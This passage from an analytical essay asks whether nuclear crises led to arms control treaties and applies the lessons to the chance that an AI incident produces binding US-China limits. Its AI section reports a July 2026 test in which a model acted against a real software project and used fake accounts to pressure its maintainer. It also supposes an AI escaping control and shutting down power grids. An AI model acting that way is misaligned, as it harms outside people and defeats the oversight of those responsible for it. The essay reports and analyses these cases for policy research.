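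- If the cables contain the offer, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If they do not, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.
- A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 either way.

Lower scores are better, so confidence improves a score only when it is justified. One prediction is weak evidence of a historian's judgement, but a few hundred could show whose methods work. A pilot project with the same title, *Predicting the Past*, set out to test up to 300 retrodictions on three subjects, one of which was nuclear proliferation.

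There is reason to expect modest results. Gill and colleagues recount that in the forecasting tournaments of the 1980s and 1990s, which collected nearly 30,000 predictions, experts who relied on one big idea did no better than random guessing. Those who drew on many ideas did somewhat better. Nobody yet knows whether the same is true of predictions about the past. Experts who draw on many ideas may also have a weakness, since Tetlock later found that they were more prone to overestimate the likelihood of a scenario when it was broken into more specific possibilities.

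Retrodiction also cannot test a counterfactual directly, because it tests claims about what happened. Even if the cables showed that Dobrynin had reported the offer, we would still have to judge what Khrushchev would have done without the crisis.

Other remedies apply directly to that judgement. Gill and colleagues suggest making an estimate, listing reasons why it may be wrong and then estimating again on different assumptions. Averaging several people's independent estimates usually helps too, because some of their errors cancel out. It would help less here if most of them had learned about the treaty from the same few books.

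They also recommend that scholars who disagree agree on a test together. For example, a historian who credits the test ban to the scare and one who credits it to China could agree on what kinds of passages in the Soviet leadership's minutes from spring 1963 would support each side, and how strongly, before either of them read the minutes. Neither could then decide after reading a passage that it had supported their view all along.

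## How much can one case teach about crises and treaties?

One case can show that a crisis may lead to a treaty, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Someone who thought a serious crisis had a 20 percent chance of producing a binding agreement might reasonably raise that estimate to about 23 percent after studying the test ban.

Estimating how often crises cause treaties requires studying many crises, including those that people have forgotten because no treaty followed. Soviet archives may one day show whether fear of war made Khrushchev drop his demand for an underground moratorium. That would help explain the 1963 treaty, but it would add only one firm case to the estimate.

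### What one case adds

Suppose someone holds the 20 percent view as firmly as if she had seen one of five crises produce a treaty (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4). A sixth crisis would raise her estimate to two in six, or 33 percent, if it clearly produced a treaty, and lower it to one in six, or 17 percent, if it clearly did not.

The Cuban crisis is harder to score because it counts as a failure if the treaty that followed came about for other reasons. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the crisis produced the treaty, slightly below the roughly even odds that the documents suggest. Her new estimate is then about 23 percent, which is 40 percent of the way from 17 percent to 33 percent. Counting the crisis as four-tenths of a success gives the same answer, since 1.4 divided by 6 is 0.23.

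If the starting view is worth n cases and c is the chance that the crisis produced the treaty, then:

new estimate = (n × old estimate + c) / (n + 1)

Starting from 20 percent, the results are:

| Starting view is worth | Clear success | 40 percent chance of success | Clear failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 cases | 33% | 23% | 17% |
| 20 cases | 24% | 21% | 19% |
| 50 cases | 22% | 20% | 20% |

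A clear success triples the estimate of someone with almost no prior evidence but hardly changes the estimate of someone who has already seen 20 cases. The estimate rises only if c is higher than the starting figure. Someone who began at 50 percent, and whose view was as firm as if it rested on five cases, would drop to 48 percent after studying the test ban.

The value of c depends partly on how likely a treaty was anyway. Suppose 20 of 100 crises produce an agreement, and 30 percent of the other 80 are followed by one that would have come anyway. That adds 24 agreements, so crises produced 20 of the 44, or 45 percent. This estimate is close to the 40 percent used above, and it uses no archival evidence. If only 5 percent of the other 80 are followed by an agreement, that adds 4, and crises produced 20 of the 24, or 83 percent. A treaty that nobody was negotiating before a crisis would therefore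 be much better evidence that crises produce treaties than a test ban that three governments had discussed for years.

### Why people remember this crisis

People cite the Cuban crisis in this debate because a treaty followed it, so it is a biased sample. Raising the estimate from 20 to 33 percent would be right only if someone had picked a crisis without knowing how it turned out.

Suppose instead that a writer looks through ten crises and mentions any that produced a treaty. Her readers learn only that at least one of the ten did. If each crisis has a 20 percent chance of producing a treaty, the chance of that is 89 percent, so it should not surprise them much. A reader who held the 20 percent estimate as firmly as if it rested on five cases should raise it to 25 percent, even if there is no doubt that the crisis produced the treaty. If the writer looked through 30 crises, the reader should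 raise it only to 22 percent.

Sarah Bidgood, who studies nuclear diplomacy at the University of California, has looked at crises without selecting them by their results. In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (2024), she concludes that the evidence does not support the common view that such crises teach leaders restraint. In an interview, *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today’s Nuclear World* (2025), she explains that arms control followed some crises but not others. Where it did, the leaders had already believed in it. Kennedy was one of them, and the crisis gave him a better opportunity to act. A president who put more faith in deterrence might have responded to the same scare by building more weapons.

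Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* gives the crisis more credit, calling it the impetus for a decade of measures that greatly reduced the risk of nuclear war. But Bidgood (2022), in *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*, points out that Soviet deception over the missiles left deep mistrust, and that progress on arms control was almost impossible for eight months.

Bidgood's explanation works better for Kennedy than for Khrushchev, yet it was Khrushchev who changed his terms. She acknowledges that American researchers may never see the records needed to study foreign leaders' beliefs in the same way.

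In the talk *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, Bidgood proposes that crises and leaders' beliefs work together. If she is right, there may be no single rate at which crises produce agreements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis produces an agreement 35 percent of the time under leaders who already want one and 5 percent of the time under leaders who do not. If half of all leaders want one, the average is 20 percent, but the Cuban case is evidence only about the 35 percent rate, because its leaders already wanted an agreement.

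### Seven shocks and their results

| Shock | What followed | New binding limits within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin crisis, 1961 | No settlement of the dispute; Soviet tests resumed | No |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement in June 1963, test ban in August | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Reforms in the United States, no treaty on accidents | No |
| War scare, November 1983 | Missile talks broke down; a treaty in December 1987 | No |
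| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions in September 1986 | No, but binding duties to share information |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | A non-binding declaration in February 2015 | No |
| COVID-19, from early 2020 | Pandemic agreement adopted in May 2025 | No |

In 1961 East Germany built the Berlin Wall, and that October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point. In November 1983 some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack. Later that month the Soviet delegation walked out of talks on medium-range missiles because new American ones were arriving in Europe. The two governments agreed to ban such missiles in 1987, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union, so it is hard to know how much the scare contributed.

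Three Mile Island was a partial meltdown at a power station in Pennsylvania. It released little radiation, and other countries treated it as an American problem they could learn from. American regulators tightened requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body.

**Chernobyl** is the best example of a disaster that quickly led to international law. A reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected it. On 21 May, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked nuclear body, decided to have experts draft two agreements. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries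 met from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

The drafters had a lot of earlier work to use. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the agency's plans for emergency assistance back to 1959. The agency signed an assistance agreement with four Nordic countries in 1963, circulated model agreements in 1967, and published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The disaster gave governments a reason to turn this advice into law.

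The conventions also required little of them. One obliges a country to tell its neighbours promptly about an accident whose radiation might reach them. The other obliges a country asked for help to reply promptly, but lets it decide whether it can help. Neither limits how anyone builds or runs a reactor, so they resemble the hotline agreement more than the test ban.

**Fukushima** led to a proposal for such limits. An earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 caused meltdowns at three Japanese reactors. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding specific safety targets for new and existing reactors to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reports that many governments could accept such targets for new reactors, but that the effect on existing ones was controversial. China, India and the United States had also rejected efforts to strengthen the convention as intrusions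 on their sovereignty.

On 9 February 2015, the treaty's members met to consider the amendment and concluded that consensus was impossible. They instead adopted a declaration of principles that the conference's president, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, had offered as an "alternative consensus outcome". Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported that 77 countries backed the non-binding declaration and quoted Switzerland's chief nuclear safety official as saying the goal "wasn't achieved".

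**COVID-19** killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted what it calls the first pandemic agreement only on 20 May 2025. The agreement is legally binding in form, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. They were still negotiating the annex in November 2026, and the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

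The success rate for these seven cases depends heavily on what counts as success:

- New binding limits within a year: one in seven, or 14 percent.
- Any binding agreement on a related subject within a year: two in seven, or 29 percent, because Chernobyl now counts.
- Any binding agreement on a related subject within six years: five in seven, or 71 percent. Only Three Mile Island and Fukushima fail.

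If we start with an estimate of 20 percent and give it the weight of five cases, adding these counts changes it to 17, 25 and 50 percent. The last count is far too generous, because it includes the test ban as a result of both the Berlin crisis and the Cuban one. Even counting only agreements reached within a year of a crisis can mislead. Governments adopted a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, but Watanabe traces it to recommendations made in 1972 and a conference held in 1975.

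### Treaties without a disaster

Governments have also limited weapons without a disaster to prompt them. In December 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The treaty followed an international year of scientific cooperation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1971 treaty bans them from the seabed.

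The Antarctic Treaty allows inspectors to go anywhere on the continent, although the Soviet Union was then resisting more than a few inspections at home. Inspectors in Antarctica could learn little about Soviet defences, so Moscow had less reason to object.

These treaties show that a crisis isn't necessary, but only the Antarctic one was clearly unaffected by the Cuban crisis, because it came first. Some people credit the crisis with the space treaty too. The test ban may also have made the later treaties easier. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a historical survey by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that successful Cold War agreements raised the odds of further ones (CNAS, 2022). If so, counting each treaty as a separate success overstates the evidence.

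### What separates the successes?

The cases suggest six conditions that might help a shock lead to an agreement:

1. Officials already have a text, or at least know which terms could work.
2. An organisation that all sides accept can call them together.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Nobody seriously disputes what caused it.
5. The agreement costs powerful countries little.
6. Each side can detect cheating without learning too many of the other's secrets.

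Having an existing organisation probably helped governments act quickly after Chernobyl, but it cannot explain why they succeeded then and not after other crises. The IAEA also existed during Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and the WHO existed long before COVID-19. Harm across borders helps explain why Chernobyl had more effect abroad than Three Mile Island, but COVID-19 reached every continent and still led to years of argument.

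Cost better explains the different outcomes. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both accidents of the highest official severity, and the same agency hosted the talks after each. Governments promised to share information after Chernobyl, but after Fukushima some of them faced expensive changes to working reactors and refused. They had also taken many of the cheap steps by then, so the success of 1986 may have left only harder ones for 2015.

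But hindsight can bias judgments of how much an agreement required governments to give up, because the sacrifice can look small once they have signed. In July 1963 the Joint Chiefs opposed the three-environment ban because they thought it gave up too much, but a month later they supported it. To test this condition fairly, someone would have to rate each proposal, before knowing whether governments agreed to it, by how much it required them to give up.

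Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give most weight to the last condition. Inspections that are thorough enough to catch cheating may also show an enemy where to attack. In their model, one state may arm secretly while another tries to detect it. An agreement without inspections can hold only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two sides together save by having an agreement. In any period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheat gains from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished. The cost of trying is k, and δ is a discount for the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

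Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, G is 5, k is 0.1, S is 2 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 31 percent. If a frightening crisis makes both sides value an agreement twice as much, so that S is 4, a 3 percent chance is enough. So in this model, fear can make up for poor monitoring by raising the value of an agreement.

If fear worked that way after Cuba, the clearest sign would have been a comprehensive ban with only a few inspections. Instead, the governments signed a ban that posed no monitoring problem for fear to overcome. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in most Cold War agreements, which covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. They also find it between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships, whose construction spies could follow.

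The CNAS survey also leaves crises out of its main conditions for successful arms control. It emphasises how useful a weapon is, how horrible it seems, how clear the rule is, whether countries can comply and check that others do, and how many countries must agree. It covers why limits last as well as why governments adopt them, so a crisis could still affect when governments sign.

Seven cases are too few to choose between these explanations. Six conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. An irrelevant feature can also match the outcomes by chance. Suppose two of the seven shocks count as successes and an irrelevant feature is present in exactly two of the seven. The chance that those two are the successes is 1 in 21. A writer who tries 20 such features, each independent of the others, has a 62 percent chance of finding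 at least one that is present in both successes and absent from every other case.

Adding a case can also change the conclusion. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to binding limits on a large industry, cutting production of the chemicals responsible. This case supports the idea that preparation matters, since governments had adopted a framework treaty on ozone two months before the scientists published. But whether someone thinks shocks often or rarely lead to real limits depends on whether they start with the ozone hole or leave it out.

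### A less selective count

Researchers could reduce this problem by starting from complete lists of agreements and crises. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database at Uppsala University, first released in 2024, that covers arms control agreements since 1817. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses the database to study 128 agreements up to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no system of oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

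That peak came after the Cold War ended, which suggests that better relations lead to more verified limits than fear does. But the 1990s also followed decades of fear, so a count by decade cannot separate the two effects.

A list of successful agreements can also make crises look more influential than they are. If the 128 agreements had been scattered at random over the 205 years, any three-year period would have an 85 percent chance of containing at least one. Most crises would therefore be followed by some arms control agreement within three years, even if crises had no effect. A useful count has to match each crisis with agreements between the same countries on a related subject, and compare the result with how often such agreements occur in ordinary years.

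A study of crises and treaties also needs to include proposals that failed. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* presents a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that nobody signed. A researcher who had the date of each proposal, and a list of crises compiled without looking at what followed them, could compare how often governments sign a pending proposal in the year after a crisis with how often they sign one at other times. The data would still leave out private offers, like the one Llewellyn Thompson may have made to the Soviet ambassador in 1963.

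Even this might not settle the matter. If the true chance of signing were 8 percent a quarter in ordinary times and 20 percent after a crisis, a researcher would need about 130 quarters of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the effect of a crisis lasts a year, 130 post-crisis quarters would require about 33 crises, each occurring when a relevant treaty had already been proposed.

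## Would an AI incident lead to binding international limits?

An AI incident probably wouldn't lead to binding international limits, at least while the United States and China have no draft agreement to turn to. As an illustrative estimate, a serious incident in the next year or two would have about a 7 percent chance of leading the two governments to accept binding limits on advanced AI within two years. If a workable draft were ready, the chance could be more than four times as high.

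The estimate covers a single incident short of a global catastrophe and limits that bind at least the United States and China. So far, AI incidents have mostly led to technical fixes and voluntary promises.

### Why an incident might be enough

People who hope a warning shot will lead to limits on AI argue that its worst risks are too abstract for politicians to act on until something goes wrong. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

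Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control and shuts down power grids in several countries for a week. Nobody would seriously doubt the cause, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily treat the system as the other's weapon.

An AI incident might change leaders' incentives as well as frighten them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead in AI has little reason to accept even monitoring. If that country lost control of its own system, the lead would look less valuable, and both it and its rival might want limits for their own protection.

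Supporters can also cite Chernobyl, which led to two conventions within five months. Campaigners are also ready to make use of an AI incident. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Why most incidents would fall short

The grid example is a favourable one. An incident can produce limits only if it happens early enough for governments to respond. It should also be vivid, sudden and unexpected, or people will gradually get used to the danger. They must blame AI for the incident and therefore oppose further AI development. Someone must also have a workable policy ready.

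That makes eight conditions, counting the incident happening at all. If each had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, all eight would hold only 17 percent of the time. Splitting a story into steps can make almost anything look unlikely, so this figure deserves little weight. It is more useful to see where particular incidents would fail:

- **A pandemic started with AI's help** would be vivid enough, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Governments would also want AI to help design vaccines, and they would be busy with the disease while AI companies carried on working.
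- **A cyberattack on power or water supplies** would be easier to trace to AI. But the obvious response is to use AI for defence, which means developing more of it.
- **A military success**, such as a few drones with AI-written software defeating a much larger force, would make other governments want the same software.

In all three cases AI looks useful as well as dangerous, so the kind of incident probably matters more than the number of people it harms. If an enemy misuses AI, a government has a reason to stay ahead. A loss of control gives it a reason to slow down, but only if it believes its own systems could fail in the same way.

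The Cuban crisis would not have met all these conditions either, since nuclear testing did not cause it. If it helped to produce the treaty, it probably did so indirectly, by making the two leaders want some agreement with each other. Similarly, a confrontation unrelated to AI, such as a war scare over Taiwan, could lead to limits on AI. That would resemble October 1962 more closely than an AI accident would, but the leaders would still need an agreement they could realistically reach.

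### The test ban in 1962 and AI in 2026

| | Test ban, October 1962 | Advanced AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Two Western drafts in Geneva | No government text that would limit advanced AI |
| Standing forum | An eighteen-nation conference, with a sub-committee of the three nuclear powers | A new US-China dialogue and UN discussions, none with a mandate to negotiate limits |
| Parties | Three governments that owned their weapons | Two leading countries, several private companies and other countries that host chips |
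| Checking from outside | Yes, for a three-environment ban | Partly: data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Cost of signing | Moderate, since tests could continue underground | High for limits on capability, low for pledges of human control |
| Contact between leaders | Private letters about the terms of a ban | Three meetings in 2026 and a fourth due in December |

**Contact between the leaders** is the only condition more favorable to AI limits now than it was to the test ban in 1963. Kennedy and Khrushchev never met after 1961, whereas Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

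But Kennedy and Khrushchev were arguing in their letters over specific terms, such as whether a pause in underground tests should last five years. Trump and Xi have no such terms to argue over, and they disagree about whether there should be any. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi asked that the two countries deal with security risks together (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

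**The forum** dates only from September, when Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). If the two sides settled on such assessments, they would have the beginnings of a draft agreement. By 5 December, however, there was no public sign that the November round had taken place.

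Other institutions address the problem less directly. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. But it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, does not limit how capable a system may be, and lets governments exempt national security. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which can impose obligations.

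**The number of parties** is fairly small, since an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the leading developers. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats a warning by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Kennedy had to win over the Joint Chiefs in 1963, and a president who wanted limits on AI would also have to deal with firms that stood to lose money. Daley adds that a working agreement would need the cooperation of other countries with advanced chips and cloud services.

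### The cheap limits are hard to check

The three-environment ban required the signatories to give up fairly little, and it was easy to check. A limit on AI with both qualities is hard to find.

The closest thing to a limit that would require governments to give up little is a promise to keep people in charge of weapons. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. An observer who saw a missile launch could not tell whether a person had made the decision or had merely pressed a button when the software recommended it.

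Limits on the training of large models would be easier to check but much more expensive. Training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that need a lot of power and cooling, so other countries can find many of the sites. Daley considers an agreement that would require each side to declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computing.

To confirm that a run had stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. The same site might serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors could also learn how quickly the country could assemble computing power in an emergency and where its bottlenecks were. Khrushchev similarly feared what inspectors might learn in the Soviet Union.

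Daley thinks these difficulties make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring tools don't necessarily end this cycle, because an AI system that is good at spotting a hidden training run is also good at extracting secrets from the data.

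Researchers are working on ways for chips to prove how they have been used without revealing the details. So far they have measured and reduced leaks of those details in a few narrow tasks, and Daley writes that nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state. Fujimoto and Benz write that inspectors under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles could tell a banned missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons it emitted, but that no comparable instrument can show that an AI system will behave safely.

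Binding limits would also be a large sacrifice for the United States because its officials see the country's lead in AI as protection. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting the US government tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

### What recent incidents led to

In November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that hackers had used its coding agent to carry out most of a spying campaign with little human help. The company disrupted the campaign and argued that it should keep developing such models because defenders needed the same abilities, the response that sceptics of warning shots expect.

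The incident of July 2026 was closer to a loss of control. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project on the internet and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. The institute and Anthropic investigated the model's conduct, but no international rule followed.

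Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel two months after that test. The timing is weak evidence that the test caused the agreement, as it is for Cuba and the test ban. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation, and quotes both governments describing the dialogue in general terms, as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits.

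The largest scare so far concerned encryption. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The responses differed by level:

- **Companies:** Anthropic and OpenAI brought the replacement of their own encryption forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to cryptographic research, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Three days earlier, eight technology companies had backed the American government's call for everyone to switch faster (Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026)).
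- **The American government:** On 2 December the National Security Agency called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, later reminded the companies of their commitments under the White House Accord, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report.
- **Other governments:** By 5 December there was no public sign of a joint international response.

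The White House Accord is voluntary. Six companies signed it on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

It is too early to know how other governments will respond to the encryption findings. The incident was sudden, it alarmed investors, and nobody disputed AI's part in it, yet the immediate response was to repair encryption rather than restrict AI development. One reason is that the American standards agency had already published replacement standards. Companies and officials turned to what was prepared, much as the negotiators of 1963 did.

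The findings would also be an awkward first case for the incident channel. Chinese intelligence services could exploit the weaknesses if Washington described them to Beijing, but saying nothing would leave one of the year's most serious AI discoveries unreported through the channel.

### How far should 1963 change the estimate?

The estimate of 7 percent comes from treating a ready draft as the main difference between cases. Let d be the chance that a workable draft exists when the incident happens. Suppose an incident leads to binding limits 30 percent of the time with a draft and 4 percent of the time without one:

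chance of limits = 0.30 × d + 0.04 × (1 − d)

All these numbers are invented, but they are not very far from the historical record: one of seven major shocks led to new binding limits within a year. d is perhaps 10 percent, because Trump opposes global rules and neither government has proposed a text, and this gives 6.6 percent.

The Cuban crisis is evidence only about the first term, because a draft existed in 1962. If the 30 percent figure is given the weight of five cases, adding Cuba as a sixth, with a 40 percent chance that the crisis produced the treaty, raises the figure to 32 percent. The table shows how that changes the whole estimate, and how the estimate would change if historians established that the crisis did or did not produce the treaty.

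| Chance that a draft is ready | Before considering 1963 | If the crisis did not produce the treaty | If there is a 40 percent chance that it did | If it certainly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 40 percent | 14% | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| 100 percent | 30% | 25% | 32% | 42% |

For AI as it stands now, the estimated chance that an incident would lead to binding international limits changes by about two percentage points depending on why Khrushchev signed the test ban, and by about 25 depending on whether a draft treaty exists. Someone who cites the test ban as proof that a near-disaster will produce a treaty is therefore relying on the part of the case that matters least today.

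The weight the formula gives to drafts is based on a handful of cases, including the 1963 test ban. A terrible enough incident might also produce an agreement from scratch in a few months. If so, 4 percent is too low for the worst incidents, though probably not for ones like those of 2025 and 2026.

A series of incidents would also be more likely than a single one to produce binding limits. If each incident had an independent 7 percent chance of doing so, five would have a 30 percent chance and ten would have a 52 percent chance. But the chances would hardly be independent. A government that had dismissed four incidents would probably dismiss the fifth, and the public might by then regard such incidents as normal.

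### Does fast progress help or hurt?

The missile crisis may have changed only the date of the test ban. A later treaty would have meant more fallout, but it would still have been worth signing. Timing could matter more for AI. If systems become too powerful to control within a few years, an agreement that arrives three years late may achieve very little, and an incident that brings it forward would determine whether there were useful limits at all.

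However, an incident can make leaders more willing to sign without speeding up the technical work. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring methods that negotiators later used in the comprehensive test ban of 1996. Daley thinks a similar group of scientists for AI would have to work in short cycles and should start before governments harden their positions. The technology being limited also changes quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, and some models improve when they spend longer on a question, with no new training run for a monitor to detect.

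The quarterly model used for the test ban suggests which effect is larger. Suppose the chance of an agreement is 0.2 percent a quarter without an incident and 0.9 percent after one, which fits the estimate of 7 percent over two years. The incident then makes an agreement more than four times as likely, but raises the chance within a single year only from about 1 percent to 4 percent. Fast progress therefore makes an agreement that follows an incident more valuable but also less likely, because there is less time to reach it. People who expect very rapid progress have the most reason to draft an agreement before an incident happens.

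Governments could announce a pause in large training runs within days of an incident, much as the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. But that moratorium collapsed, even though it was easier to monitor than a pause in training would be.

### Channels before limits?

An AI incident is more likely to lead to a communication channel than a limit, just as the Cuban crisis led more clearly to the hotline than to the test ban. In both cases, a channel is cheap to set up and doesn't restrict either side's technology. Daley makes a related argument about monitoring, that two rivals who both fear surprise may agree to warn each other about large training runs even if neither would accept a cap.

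The events of 2026 fit this pattern closely. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries agreed on an incident channel without waiting for a disaster, but that their September summit produced no major breakthroughs. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too soon for AI arms control, and that governments could start with measures that build confidence through openness.

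The two governments have already agreed to a channel, so the next incident cannot produce the same result. It could lead them to strengthen that agreement, which badly needs improvement. They have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The incident could instead convince them that talking is not enough, for example if a model escaped its developers' control despite a timely warning. Pressure for limits would then grow.

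A channel could also make limits easier to agree on, because using it requires the two sides to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and a treaty would need similar definitions. It could instead become a substitute for limits, if leaders pointed to it whenever someone asked for more. Evidence from the hotline does not settle which effect is more likely, because negotiators had been working on a test ban for years before the hotline existed.

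### What should change the estimate?

These developments should raise it:

- Washington and Beijing exchange a written text that would restrict something, even if they disagree about most of it. If that raised the chance of a ready draft from 10 to 40 percent, the estimate would go from 7 to 15 percent.
- Technical experts from both countries jointly test monitoring methods, including how many secrets those methods reveal.
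- One government uses the incident channel to report a failure of its own, at some cost to its reputation.
- After an incident, a government restricts its own companies' development of AI and does not just ask them to fix the fault.
- Officials in both countries begin to describe loss of control as a danger that a lead in AI cannot protect them from.

These should lower it:

- The leaders meet in Miami in December without setting a date for further AI talks, or the dialogue lapses.
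- Companies learn to spread large training runs across many small sites, so that outsiders can no longer find them.
- Either government cites an incident as a reason to build faster.
- A vivid incident, clearly caused by AI and felt in both countries, passes without any move toward limits. One such failure would lower the estimate only to about 6 percent, since it is low already, but it would count heavily against anyone who had expected the first real disaster to be enough.

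Another joint statement that people should stay in charge of AI would be little reason to change the estimate, because both governments can make one without giving anything up.
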